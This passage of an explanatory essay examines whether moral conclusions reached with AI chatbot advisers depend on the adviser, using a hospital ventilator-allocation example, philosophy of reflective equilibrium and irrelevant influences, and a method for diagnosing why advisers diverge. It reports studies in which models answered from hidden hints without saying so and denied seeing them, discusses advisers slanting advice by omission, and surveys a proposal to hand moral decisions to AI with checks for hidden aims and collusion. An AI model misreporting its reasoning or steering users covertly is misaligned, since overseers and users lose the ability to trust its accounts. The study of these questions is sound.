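Baumgaertner and Lassiter count two equilibria as different even if they disagree about only one case, so their ten end points might be close together. Their ban on reopening cases probably also exaggerates the effect of early decisions. But their model is closer to a conversation with a chatbot, in which a person considers one example after another and rarely goes back over them all. Both models are nearer to narrow than to wide equilibrium. Michael DePaul, who has defended the wide version, expects it to leave a small number of significantly different moral views.

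These results suggest another kind of rerun. An adviser chooses which cases to raise and in what order. When a case conflicts with a principle, the adviser may suggest an exception to the principle or call the intuition a bias. The committee member could therefore ask an adviser to go through the same cases in a different order, or to defend the principle or intuition he gave up last time.

In a later simulation by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, which Brun and colleagues summarise, people could see how others had classified a case, and groups that communicated more were more likely to converge. A chatbot that tells every user how most philosophers judge a case might also make users more likely to converge, even if most philosophers were wrong.

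### What several end points mean if there are moral facts, or if there are none

Moral realists think there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone concludes. Two end points do not count against this view, since people's reflection could lead to different conclusions while the facts stay the same. As Baumgaertner and Lassiter read him, the philosopher Michael Smith seems to hold that realism is true only if rational inquirers would converge on one moral view. Even then, the committee member's divergent runs would be weak evidence against realism, because a few hours with chatbots fall far short of the inquiry Smith has in mind. A realist can still use the test to find out how unreliable a way of deliberating is.

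Constructivists think that moral facts depend on where some suitable procedure of reasoning would lead. If reflection with a good adviser is such a procedure, its end point helps to make a policy right, as well as being evidence that it is right. Two different end points would then suggest that neither policy is uniquely correct. A constructivist could avoid this conclusion by arguing that one adviser broke the procedure, for instance by concealing an objection. The test would therefore need an account of which advisers belong in moral reasoning, and comparing their conclusions cannot supply one.

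Rawls's own constructivism was more modest. In his later work, he hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which citizens with different moral outlooks accept the same political principles for their own reasons, so that they agree on verdicts without agreeing on reasons. Richard Lohse has simulated how such a consensus might arise and found that it becomes more likely when more of the outlooks imply the shared principles. A hospital could look for a policy of this kind by asking several advisers to reason from different outlooks and finding one that all of them support. It would not need to decide which outlook is right.

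If the right answer depends on a person's own values, a colleague's reaching a different policy does not undermine the committee member's conclusion. It is more troubling if his own runs reach two different conclusions, because both started from the same values. Those values may not settle the question, as with the simulated people whose commitments fitted two principles equally well. In that case, an adviser that tips him toward lotteries has not led him into error, but it has made a choice for him that he will probably think he made himself.

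Scanlon denies that any of this makes moral justification merely relative. When two people reach conflicting equilibria, he recommends looking for where they diverged and asking who made the better decision there. If neither did, the two views may be equally justified, and he thinks that judgment is as objective as a judgment that one is better.

### Is equilibrium enough?

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue that reflective equilibrium is not enough. Somebody could be calm, well informed and confident, and still judge that killing people at random is morally required. This would count as a considered judgment under the usual method, and the person could build a coherent set of principles around it. Kelly and McGrath also think that a good method "should lead rational inquirers who impeccably follow that method to converge". They think people should begin only with judgments they are justified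 in holding.

Defenders reply that nobody can pick out the justified judgments without relying on moral and philosophical theories, which reflection is supposed to assess. They add that a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism could follow every laboratory procedure and still publish nonsense, and nobody would conclude that the procedures were worthless. Scanlon accepts that someone can search for equilibrium conscientiously and still hold unjustified principles. Starting from justified judgments would not guarantee convergence either. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, people who began with the same principle and intuitions, and considered the cases in the same order, could still diverge.

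The objection also applies to the adviser test. The believer in random killing could consult ten advisers, reject all their arguments and still have an adviser-robust conclusion. An ordinary prejudice can survive in the same way, and more easily if the advisers are too polite to challenge it.

Richard Brandt similarly complained in 1985 that the method "seems to amount to no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". This fairly describes narrow equilibrium, but Rawls allowed that reflection could radically change a person's sense of justice, and DePaul describes people who undergo a moral conversion after reading Marx or Nietzsche. In the model by Beisbart and colleagues, the method becomes more conservative as faithfulness gets more weight. The committee member gave up his judgment about age when that weight was 0.10 and kept it when the weight was 0.44. Beisbart and Brun have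 since argued that one version of the method can answer all the main objections, although that version gives up the usual link between reflective equilibrium and the theory that beliefs are justified by fitting together.

How conservative a person is about their starting judgments will also affect their test results. Someone who gives those judgments great weight will tend to reach the same conclusion with every adviser, while someone open to conversion may change their mind each time they hear a new argument. So a stable conclusion does not necessarily reflect better thinking than an unstable one. The committee member can check how open he is by discussing with an adviser a strong argument against a judgment he considers settled. If no argument could change his mind, it is unsurprising that his conclusion stayed the same when he changed advisers.

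## Finding out why two advisers led to different conclusions

In the hospital's experiment, people who consulted adviser C were much less likely than those who consulted A or B to favour giving ventilators to the patients likely to live longest. The results don't show what C did differently. If C gave a wrong survival figure, the hospital could correct it, but if C gave more weight to equal chances, the hospital might have no grounds for correcting that.

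### Possible causes, in the order to check them

The organisers should first check for causes that could make later checks meaningless. For example, comparing how two advisers weighed the arguments is pointless if they answered different questions.

| Possible cause | What would reveal it | Rerun that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | Repeats with one adviser differ about as much as runs with different advisers | More repeats with each adviser, changing nothing |
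| Different questions | The advisers restate the question in ways that could have different answers | The same advisers, all starting from one written restatement |
| Different facts | A factual claim appears in one adviser's replies but not the other's, or the two contradict each other | The same advisers, all using one factual brief |
| Different considerations | One adviser raises an argument that the other never mentions | The same advisers, all discussing one list of arguments |
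| Different weights | Both raise the same considerations but rank them differently | The same list, with one consideration made stronger until each adviser changes its recommendation |
| An error of reasoning | An adviser's conclusion doesn't follow from what it said earlier | The same conversation, continued after someone corrects the error |
| A push toward an answer | People follow the recommendation even when the facts and arguments are the same | The same material with the recommendation removed or reversed |

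The chi-square test makes chance an unlikely explanation for the groups' results. But the committee member has only his own runs, so he would need to repeat them with each adviser before investigating further.

Next, he should check whether an adviser answered a different question or interpreted the same question in a contested way. If C discusses which policy the public would accept, it has changed the question. If C takes "fair" to mean an equal chance for everyone, it has chosen a meaning he deliberately left open, and that choice is part of the influence he wants to measure. He can use his tree of choices to find where two conclusions diverged.

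An error may be harmless. Suppose A says that a lottery for 10 ventilators among 30 patients would give each a 1 in 10 chance, when the correct figure is 1 in 3. He could copy the conversation up to that point, correct the figure and ask a colleague to continue it. If the colleague still favours priority, the error may not have mattered.

Different considerations and different weights are easy to confuse, because either can make one adviser seem to care more about equality. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, had models fill in a form that separates them. For each moral scenario, a model listed the features that mattered, gave them weights adding up to 100, explained why each one mattered, reached a verdict and named any missing information. The committee member could ask each adviser to do the same, and fill in the form himself after each conversation. Suppose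 the advisers give these invented weights:

| Consideration | Policy it favours | Adviser A | Adviser C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life saved | Priority | 50 | 30 |
| Avoiding treatment that soon fails | Priority | 20 | 15 |
| Equal chances | Lots | 30 | 30 |
| What ranking patients tells disabled people | Lots | Not mentioned | 25 |

A's weights favour priority by 70 to 30, a lead of 40 points. C's favour lots by 55 to 45, a lead of 10, so the advisers are 50 points apart. If he removes the consideration about disabled people, which A never mentioned, and scales C's other weights up to 100, C favours priority by 60 to 40. By this calculation, 30 of the 50 points came from the extra consideration and 20 from the weights. If he instead adds the consideration to A's list with a weight of 25 out of 100, the split is 35 and 15, so the extra consideration accounts for most of the difference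 either way.

### The swap method

In the *swap method*, the organisers replace each adviser's own material with shared material, one kind at a time, to find which replacement removes the difference in conclusions. They recruit new people for each step so that earlier steps don't influence their answers.

1. Everyone gets the same factual brief. The advisers also receive it, with instructions to add no other facts.
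2. Everyone also gets the same list of arguments, which the organisers compile from all three advisers' replies.
3. The advisers also discuss the arguments in the same order.

The hospital's question says only that doctors can predict survival "reasonably well". Suppose the transcripts show that C told people the predictions were wrong for one patient in three, while A and B said one in ten. The hospital's own records say one in six, so the organisers put that figure in the brief. With 40 people per adviser at each step, the invented results are:

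| What the groups share | Support for priority with A | With B | With C | Gap between C and the average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 60% | 65% | 35% | 27.5 points |
| The question and the factual brief | 55% | 60% | 50% | 7.5 points |
| The list of arguments as well | 55% | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| The order as well | 52.5% | 57.5% | 52.5% | 2.5 points |

The gap falls by 20 points when everyone gets the brief, so about that much of it came from differences in the facts the advisers gave. Support rises among C's users because C's figure was too pessimistic, and falls among the other advisers' users because their figure was too optimistic. Any gap that remains after the last step could come from weights, errors, a push toward an answer or chance.

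These groups are too small to support a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the 20-point fall runs from −6 to 46 points, so the brief may have made no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, the organisers would need about 140 people with the brief and 140 without it for each adviser, or 840 in all. Detecting a fall of 2.5 points would take about 64 times as many people.

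Researchers could first try the steps without human participants, by asking each adviser for a recommendation many times with and without the brief. This costs little and shows which step is worth testing on people. It can't replace the test on people, since an adviser may recommend something different in conversation, as ChatGPT did in the donation experiment.

The closest precedent comes from economics. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025) had 146 research teams estimate how DACA, a US policy that protects some immigrants who arrived as children from deportation, affected their chances of working full-time. Each team did the task three times, making most of the decisions itself the first time. The second time, the organisers specified which people to compare, to find out whether a vague question had caused the teams' estimates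 to differ. The third time, they also supplied cleaned data.

The researchers measured disagreement by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results. It rose from 3.1 percentage points to 4.0, then fell to 2.4. The rise came largely from teams that did not fully follow the instructions. An adviser could also fail to follow its instructions, so the organisers should check the transcripts. If some advisers did, it is better to fix the instructions and repeat the step than to drop those conversations, which could make the groups less comparable.

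The fall to 2.4 points was not strong evidence either, because the reduction in variance was not statistically significant. The spread in the number of people each team analysed shrank from 295,187 to almost zero. By the third round, most teams were studying the same people but still disagreed about three-quarters as much as at the start. Two advisers with the same brief could likewise lead people to different conclusions.

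### Separating the recommendation from the reasons

Removing an adviser's arguments may not remove its influence. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* describes a trolley experiment in which participants judged whether it was right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five people. When a "moral advisor" recommended pushing and gave an argument, 75% thought it was right. Without the argument, 78% did. When the advisor recommended against pushing, 18% thought it was right with an argument and 19% without one. The results were similar when the researchers named ChatGPT as the source. Perhaps people facing a painful choice welcome any way out and find their reasons afterwards.

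Facts and arguments mattered much more in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). In the first of its two experiments, 1,290 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI system that disputed it, and the researchers changed one feature of the procedure at a time for different groups. Among the 333 people who had the standard conversation, belief fell by an average of 10.9 points on a 0–100 scale. When the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, or telling the AI to inform rather than persuade, made no detectable difference.

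Each comparison could reliably detect a feature's influence only if removing the feature cut the effect by more than about half, so smaller influences may have gone unnoticed. When the AI could not use evidence, it told more stories and appealed more to empathy, so removing one feature also changed others. The two experiments' results are compatible, since someone who has believed a conspiracy theory for years may need evidence to give it up, while someone who has just met a trolley problem may have no settled view. The ventilator question probably lies between these cases, so the hospital should test the recommendation separately.

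Park and colleagues' study of advisers for everyday dilemmas provides a design for finding out why two advisers led to different conclusions. A questionnaire measured which of two competing values mattered more to each participant. For each dilemma, the researchers prepared four replies, one for each combination of two possible decisions and two values that could justify them. They kept only replies whose decision and value other people could identify at least 85% of the time.

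The hospital could write four replies in the same way:

| | Recommends priority | Recommends lots |
|---|---|---|
| **Argues from equal treatment** | One medical rule for everybody leaves no room for favouritism | Everyone has the same chance |
| **Argues from saving years of life** | The ventilators go to those who gain most | A lottery is quick, and patients die during delays |

If people's verdicts follow the adviser's recommendation whatever reason it gives, the recommendation has most of the influence. If the recommendation affects their verdicts only when a particular value supports it, the reasons matter too.

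Park and colleagues found that people cared about both the values and the decision in the advice, but in ways that depended on what the adviser would do. When people chose whom to ask, they most often picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. The adviser that matched both received 31% of choices, and the one that matched only the decision received 29%. The researchers then asked which adviser, if any, people would use for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates. The preference for the adviser that shared only their values disappeared, and no adviser was reliably ahead.

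People were more likely to refuse all three advisers the more control an adviser would have. They did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about drafting a message and 38% of choices about letting an adviser act for them. People with stronger value preferences refused more often, at least for consulting and drafting. The choices were hypothetical, and people made them without seeing how the advisers would handle the new tasks.

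### Where the diagnosis can fail

**Stated reasons may not be the real ones.** The form for collecting weights is useful only if an adviser's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer, which researchers call *faithfulness*. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models often answered according to a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) adds that some models denied seeing hints that had demonstrably affected their answers. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that reordering multiple-choice options can also change an answer with no sign of this in the stated reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a test of 12 open-weight models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

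*Position* (2026) describes one way to test a stated reason, which is to change the factor that the model called decisive and see whether its answer changes accordingly. If C recommends lots on the grounds that ranking patients would insult disabled people, the committee member could add that the local disability groups have endorsed the ranking. If C still recommends lots with equal confidence, that reason was probably not decisive. He should also ask for the weights several times in new conversations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments, in which case its weights might change each time. His own account of why he changed his mind may be just as unreliable. The swap method depends less on such accounts because it compares people's verdicts under different conditions.

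**Causes interact.** C's claim that doctors are often wrong makes the argument against ranking patients more persuasive, and without that argument the claim may hardly matter. The organisers could therefore get a different answer by sharing the arguments first. Suppose they test all four combinations, and the gaps are:

| | Each adviser's own arguments | The same list of arguments |
|---|---|---|
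| **Each adviser's own facts** | 27.5 points | 12.5 points |
| **The same factual brief** | 7.5 points | 5 points |

The brief closes 20 points of the gap if it comes first, but only 7.5 if it comes after the list of arguments. The list closes 15 points if it comes first and 2.5 if it comes second. Averaged over the two orders, facts account for 13.75 points and arguments for 8.75. The organisers should report all four gaps, because facts account for 20 points only when the advisers choose their own arguments.

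**An adviser can steer people by leaving things out.** A could mention only true facts and sound arguments and still favour priority by never bringing up disabled patients. Nobody would notice this from A's replies alone. A list of arguments compiled from all three advisers' replies would expose the omission if B or C raised the point, but it would lack anything all three left out. The organisers should ask people with different interests in the policy, such as an intensive-care nurse and a disability advocate, to add to the list before anyone uses it. The brief can also leave things out, so two people could each draft one and compare them.

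An omission may just be an oversight. In Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, which used scenarios from earlier research, all six models did at least as well as ordinary people. In the second, the researchers hid the morally relevant features among irrelevant details, and several models were significantly worse than people at finding them. Newer models have replaced all six, but the result suggests that an adviser may leave out more when a user tells it a long, untidy story than when the organisers give it a neat question.

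To tell an oversight from a slant, the organisers can ask A the same question 20 times and count how often it leaves out each argument. If it omits arguments for drawing lots in 15 conversations and arguments for priority in two, its advice is slanted towards priority, whether or not anyone intended that.

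## What to do with a conclusion that depends on the adviser

Suppose the committee member has corrected adviser C's wrong survival figure, and his verdict still depends on which adviser he talks to. After talking to A, he averages 8 on his scale and is 80% confident that it is fairer to give priority to the patients likely to live longest. After talking to C, he averages 3 and is 80% confident that drawing lots is fairer. When he repeats the exercise with the same adviser, his ratings differ by a point or less. He has to recommend a policy next month and doesn't know whether to trust either conclusion.

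### Does it matter that he could have concluded otherwise?

Philosophers call this the problem of *irrelevant influences*, meaning influences on a belief that have no bearing on whether it is true. The best-known example comes from G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") from those that are true because of how the world is ("some bachelors own cats"). Harvard-trained philosophers tended to reject the distinction, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted it because he had gone to Oxford. This disturbed him, since going to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

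Ronald Dworkin thought people should not be troubled to discover that a belief depends on their upbringing. Either they have good reasons for the belief or they don't, and if they do, they can "count it as a piece of luck" that their upbringing led them to it. The committee member could likewise say he was lucky to consult A. But he would have said the same about C straight after talking to C, and at most one of them can have led him to the right conclusion.

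Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, gives a general reason to reject Dworkin's answer. She imagines people who watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell them that hidden cues in half the videos pushed viewers toward one reading of the data, but won't reveal who saw which video. A participant can't sensibly conclude that she saw the ordinary video because pet therapy works. Anyone might be influenced by hidden cues, but she has learned that there is a 50% chance she was, and she can't use the belief in question to dismiss that chance.

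Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. By this standard, Cohen should worry if he thinks Harvard trains philosophers as well as Oxford does and that the question has a right answer, because one of the two groups must then be wrong. He needn't worry if, say, Harvard's leading critic of the distinction was so charismatic that students there adopted his views uncritically, while his Oxford counterpart was dull.

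The committee member can apply the same standard. If C agreed with whatever opinion he mentioned and A didn't, or if C made far more mistakes than A on intensive care questions he could check, he has an independent reason to trust A more. His belief that C gives too little weight to years of life is not an independent reason, because the two runs disagree about how much years of life matter.

An adviser's influence may also be relevant to whether the conclusion is true. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) begins with White's belief that a friend's baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. Similarly, if C pointed out a real drawback of ranking patients that A never mentioned, C influenced the committee member by giving him a reason. He should therefore judge the question again from a single list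 of both advisers' arguments, without their recommendations. If he reaches a steady verdict, it rests on more information than either of his original verdicts. If his verdict still depends on whom he talked to last, the advisers probably influenced him through something other than information.

### Reasonable people and equals who disagree

*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) is more reassuring. Schoenfield defends *permissivism*, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational conclusion. Palaeontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, for example, and it seems wrong to call most of them irrational. She also doubts that there is an exact number of black ravens a person must see before it becomes rational to believe that all ravens are black. On her version of permissivism, people can reasonably have different *epistemic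 standards*, which are ways of getting from evidence to belief. She argues that when the evidence permits several conclusions, someone who learns that an irrelevant factor led them to theirs needn't become much less confident.

This could reassure the daughter if a friend with a similar promise had talked to a different chatbot and reached the opposite view, since both women might be reasonable. It is less reassuring about her own two conclusions. If she had the same evidence and standards in both runs, she should have reached the same conclusion, so she probably broke her own standards in one of them. According to Vavova, Schoenfield thinks Cohen may have reason to worry on these grounds. The daughter might instead have adopted new standards during one of the conversations, but her approval of them afterwards would be weak evidence that they are better.

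A related dispute is about how to respond when someone equally capable disagrees with you. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic calculate their shares of a restaurant bill and get different answers. Adam Elga and David Christensen hold that each should estimate the chance of having made a mistake without relying on the disputed calculation, which would leave both much less confident. In 2005 Thomas Kelly, a critic of reflective equilibrium, defended a position closer to Dworkin's, that the friend who calculated correctly can stay confident. Vavova notes that Kelly had retreated from this position by 2010.

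It is hard to say whether a chatbot is the committee member's equal in moral reasoning, but the person who talked to C is as close to an equal as he will ever find. That person was himself, with the same intelligence, experience and starting view. Elga and Christensen would have him give the two conclusions equal weight unless something independent favours one. Kelly's earlier position is more useful here than in a disagreement between strangers, because the committee member has transcripts of both conversations and can look for the mistake. He should look for one that supporters of either policy would recognise, such as a false claim or a conclusion that doesn't follow. If he judges the transcripts by his current view of fairness, he will find errors mostly in the one that led to the other conclusion.

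The committee member's evidence of influence is stronger than Cohen's in one way. Cohen had to infer from other people's views what he would have believed if he had gone to Harvard. White thinks the worry in such cases is about disagreement, and it is unclear why merely possible disagreement should trouble anyone, since people can always imagine someone who disagrees. The committee member reached both conclusions himself, so he doesn't have to imagine the disagreement. His evidence is weaker in another way, because Cohen held his view after years of training, whereas an hour with a chatbot may only show that the committee member hadn't made up his mind. That is still worth knowing before he recommends a policy as if his view were settled.

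### Six ways to respond

| Response | When it fits | What he might tell the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the view, for stated reasons | He has an independent reason to distrust the other run | "I favour priority. I discounted adviser C because it agreed with whatever I said first." |
| Lower confidence | Both conclusions seem about equally trustworthy | "I am undecided between the policies, though I was 80% sure of each at different times." |
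| State the conclusion conditionally | The runs differ mainly on one value | "If equal chances matter more than years of life, we should draw lots. If not, we should give priority." |
| Choose an act acceptable under all the outcomes | Some policy is defensible on either view | "We should draw lots within groups." |
| Gather more runs | He has few runs, and more could change what he recommends | "I will do ten more conversations with each adviser before the meeting." |
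| Suspend judgment | The case is evenly balanced and nothing forces a choice | "I have no view on which policy is fairer." |

If he gives both runs equal weight, his confidence in priority falls from 80% to 50%. He could instead start from the 60% confidence he had before taking advice and treat each conversation as separate evidence. Confidence of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. Adviser A multiplied those odds by about 2.7, raising them to 4, and adviser C divided them by 6, lowering them to 0.25. Applying both changes gives odds of 0.67, or 40% confidence. This method gives more weight to whichever adviser moved him further, so a manipulative adviser would gain from it. Equal weights are safer unless he has checked the arguments that moved him.

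Sometimes a small reduction in confidence is enough. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, considers a theist who becomes slightly less confident in her belief in God after learning that it is due to her religious upbringing. He argues against the view that her response is reasonable but the discovery, by itself, does not affect how well justified her belief is.

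A conditional conclusion can survive a change of adviser even when the verdict doesn't. Here it could be "if equal chances matter more than years of life, we should draw lots", and the committee can then discuss whether equal chances do matter more. The condition has to say more than the verdict does, since "if lots are fairer, we should draw lots" would survive any change of adviser just because it nearly repeats itself.

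**Choosing an act acceptable under all the outcomes.** Suppose ten of the 30 patients would live about 30 more years with treatment, ten about 15 years and ten about 3 years. The hospital could reserve five ventilators for the first group, three for the next and two for the last, and draw lots within each group. With invented judgments in the last two columns, the policies compare like this:

| Policy | Years of life saved | Chance for a patient with 30 years | Chance for a patient with 3 years | His view after A | His view after C |
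|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 300 | 100% | 0% | Best | Unacceptable |
| Lots among all 30 | 160 on average | 33% | 33% | Unacceptable | Best |
| Lots within groups | 201 on average | 50% | 20% | Acceptable | Acceptable |

A policy halfway between two views may be unacceptable on one or both of them. Someone who thinks each patient has a right to an equal chance might reject chances of 50% and 20% as firmly as chances of 100% and 0%, and someone who wants to save the most years would see that the compromise gives up 99 of them. The committee member has to describe the compromise to both advisers and ask himself after each conversation whether he could defend it. The daughter may find this easier, because a fortnight in a care home while she rests might be acceptable whether or not her promise still binds her, and she could bring her father home afterwards.

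**Gathering more runs.** In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief worries people but doesn't justify giving the belief up. He argues that they then have a practical reason to do something about the worry. Someone whose verdicts after two runs differ by slightly more than his margin is in roughly this position, and an obvious response is to do more runs. He should decide how many beforehand, because continuing until the conclusions match would be adviser shopping.

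**Suspending judgment.** The committee member can suspend judgment about which policy is fairer, but the hospital still has to allocate its ventilators. If the committee recommends nothing, the ventilators may go to whoever arrives first, which neither adviser favoured. He may therefore have to vote for a policy without believing it is fairer than the alternative. The daughter has the same problem, because her father stays at home while she is undecided.

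### Decisions that are hard to undo

The hospital can review its ventilator policy every year, although nobody can bring back the patients who died under it. Other collective decisions are much harder to revisit, such as a constitutional amendment that later parliaments can't repeal. A conclusion that depends on the adviser is a worse basis for a decision like that, because people would lose the chance to correct a mistake.

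A rough calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a country is 60% confident in a permanent change that would gain 100 points if it is right and lose 100 if it is wrong. Acting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. Suppose another year of deliberation has a 50% chance of revealing the right answer, and otherwise leaves confidence at 60%. If the country learns the answer, it makes the change only if the change is right, which is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40, minus any loss from the delay, so the country should wait if that loss is less than 20 points. If it could reverse the change without any loss, it could act immediately, learn just as much and lose little. If deliberation couldn't reveal anything, waiting would only add the loss from the delay.

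Hospitals have faced a version of this question in decisions to end life support. *In Favour of Medical Dissensus* (Wilkinson, Truog and Savulescu, 2015) quotes an account of newborn intensive care in which treatment continued if even one member of staff thought it should. The justification was that stopping is irrevocable, whereas doctors can reassess a baby who is still on treatment. Wilkinson and colleagues reject such rules, arguing that requiring near-unanimity lets the most conservative doctor decide for a family with quite different values, and probably prolongs some futile treatment. Continuing treatment can also do harm, so it isn't simply the safe option.

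Wilkinson and colleagues would let doctors discuss ending treatment with a family, and proceed, if at least one member of the team endorses ending it after reflection and would take over the patient's care. This approach suits decisions that the patient's values can settle, and it would suit many private questions on which advisers disagree. It doesn't suit the ventilator policy, because giving a ventilator to one patient keeps it from another. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that patients' values can't determine how to share limited resources, and that the answer should reflect the values of wider society. The hospital could therefore publish the conclusion that depends on the adviser, consult the public before it adopts a policy, and set a date to review that policy.

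### Handing decisions to AI systems, or waiting

The largest irreversible decision of this kind may be whether to let AI systems make moral decisions in place of people. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually do so, because AI systems could become wiser, more virtuous and faster than any human. He notes that past societies practised oppression and cruelty that now seem obviously wrong, and thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. He thinks consulting AI advisers would not be enough, because people would ignore unwelcome advice. For example, he thinks most people would probably not care if a superintelligent AI told them that wild animal suffering mattered greatly.

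He would hand over most critical decisions only to systems that meet six conditions:

- There is strong evidence that they are not secretly pursuing aims of their own.
- They are good at philosophy and change their minds in response to evidence.
- They don't want to make their current values permanent.
- Their preferences are consistent and stable.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they would make.
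- They have already made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company.

To prevent one company from imposing its values, he also suggests that governments could require leading models from several developers to converge on a plan, while investigators check for collusion.

By these standards, he has to accept a delay too. He says current systems lack consistent preferences, and while systems from different developers disagree about contested moral questions, handing decisions to one of them would mean accepting that system's values. People who favour delay may still disagree with him about how much convergence would prove. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a result by the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet, which says that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows if each member is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half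 the time. A majority of 11 independent advisers would be right about 75% of the time if each were right 60% of the time, but only about 25% if each were right 40%. On contested moral questions, nobody knows which case applies, and the advisers are not independent.

The adviser test also raises a problem for his proposal that, if there are no moral facts, AI systems should act as a parliament of moral theories, with seats in proportion to the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. In his example, 50% of the seats go to people who want the greatest total welfare, 30% to people who see little or no value in creating extra happy people, and 20% to people who think an extra life is good only above some level of welfare. But if people's conclusions depend on who advises them while they reflect, the division of seats will too, and an adviser that moved a few percent of people could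 create or remove a majority.

Bentham's Bulldog responds to the worry that handing over power is irreversible by arguing that leaving power with humans can be irreversible too, since people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. This is a good reason not to treat delay as harmless, but handing over power is harder to reverse. People who keep control this year can still hand it over next year, but once they have handed it over, they can take it back only if the AI systems cooperate or someone can compel them. Bentham's Bulldog accepts part of this point, since he would like an early hand-off to include a legal process for humans to retake control.

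He also compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison assumes that observers can tell who is better. In chess they can see who wins, but nobody can check moral decisions that way. Some critics go further and fear that even well-meaning AI systems could gradually corrupt people's values. They would pause AI development for decades while people work on the underlying philosophical problems.

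The case for delay seems stronger while advisers disagree, but it weakens if the delay has no end, because careful advisers may never converge on some questions. Bentham's Bulldog himself wants a period when people consult AI on high-stakes decisions. During that period, governments could record what different systems recommend on the same questions, find out which disagreements come from different factual beliefs or errors, and see whether the rest shrink. It would be up to people to settle any that remain by voting or compromise, because they can at least vote again.

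### Does the test cause paralysis or favour bland conclusions?

Some adviser could probably change a person's mind about almost any contested question. If that possibility alone undermined a conclusion, people who took the test seriously could hardly hold any moral views. Vavova's standard avoids this problem. She contrasts it with a stricter rule, which requires people to lower their confidence unless they have independent reason to think they are not mistaken. Nobody could satisfy that rule for all their beliefs at once, because they would have to set aside everything they might use to check them. Under Vavova's standard, the mere possibility of a more persuasive adviser gives the committee member no reason to revise his conclusion, but the gap between his average verdicts of 8 and 3 does. He should set aside only the disputed judgment, and can still rely on his belief that a hospital must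 not favour rich patients when deciding what to do.

He also does not need to be confident to act. If he is 55% confident in a policy that the hospital can change next year, he can vote for it. Opponents of a policy could still delay the decision by repeatedly demanding more runs, so the committee should set the number of runs and the decision date together.

The complaint about blandness is more serious. If a committee keeps only the conclusions that every adviser supports, those conclusions will tend to be vague. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how this happened with guidelines on resuscitating extremely premature babies. When the American Academy of Pediatrics revised its guidance in 2009, it removed earlier statements about specific stages of pregnancy, leaving advice to resuscitate when the physician judges that a good outcome is reasonably likely. The committee's chair explained that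 members could not agree on precise thresholds. Three years earlier, a region of Australia had produced specific guidance by including recommendations that at least 75% of participants supported. It recommended deciding with the parents whether to resuscitate babies born between 23 and 25 weeks.

The committee member can guard against this by making his question as precise as the ventilator question before the first run, and by reporting both the conclusions that changed and those that didn't. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly want guidelines to list the options that some professionals would defend after reflection, not only those that everyone accepts.

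Unpopular conclusions are at particular risk of being wrongly abandoned. A chatbot trained on the writings of a society that accepted slavery would probably have talked many people out of abolitionism, and an abolitionist who consulted several such chatbots would have found that his conclusion depended on the adviser. He would still have been right to keep it, and he could have justified this without assuming that slavery was wrong, because the people who wrote most of the training text profited from slavery or lived among those who did.
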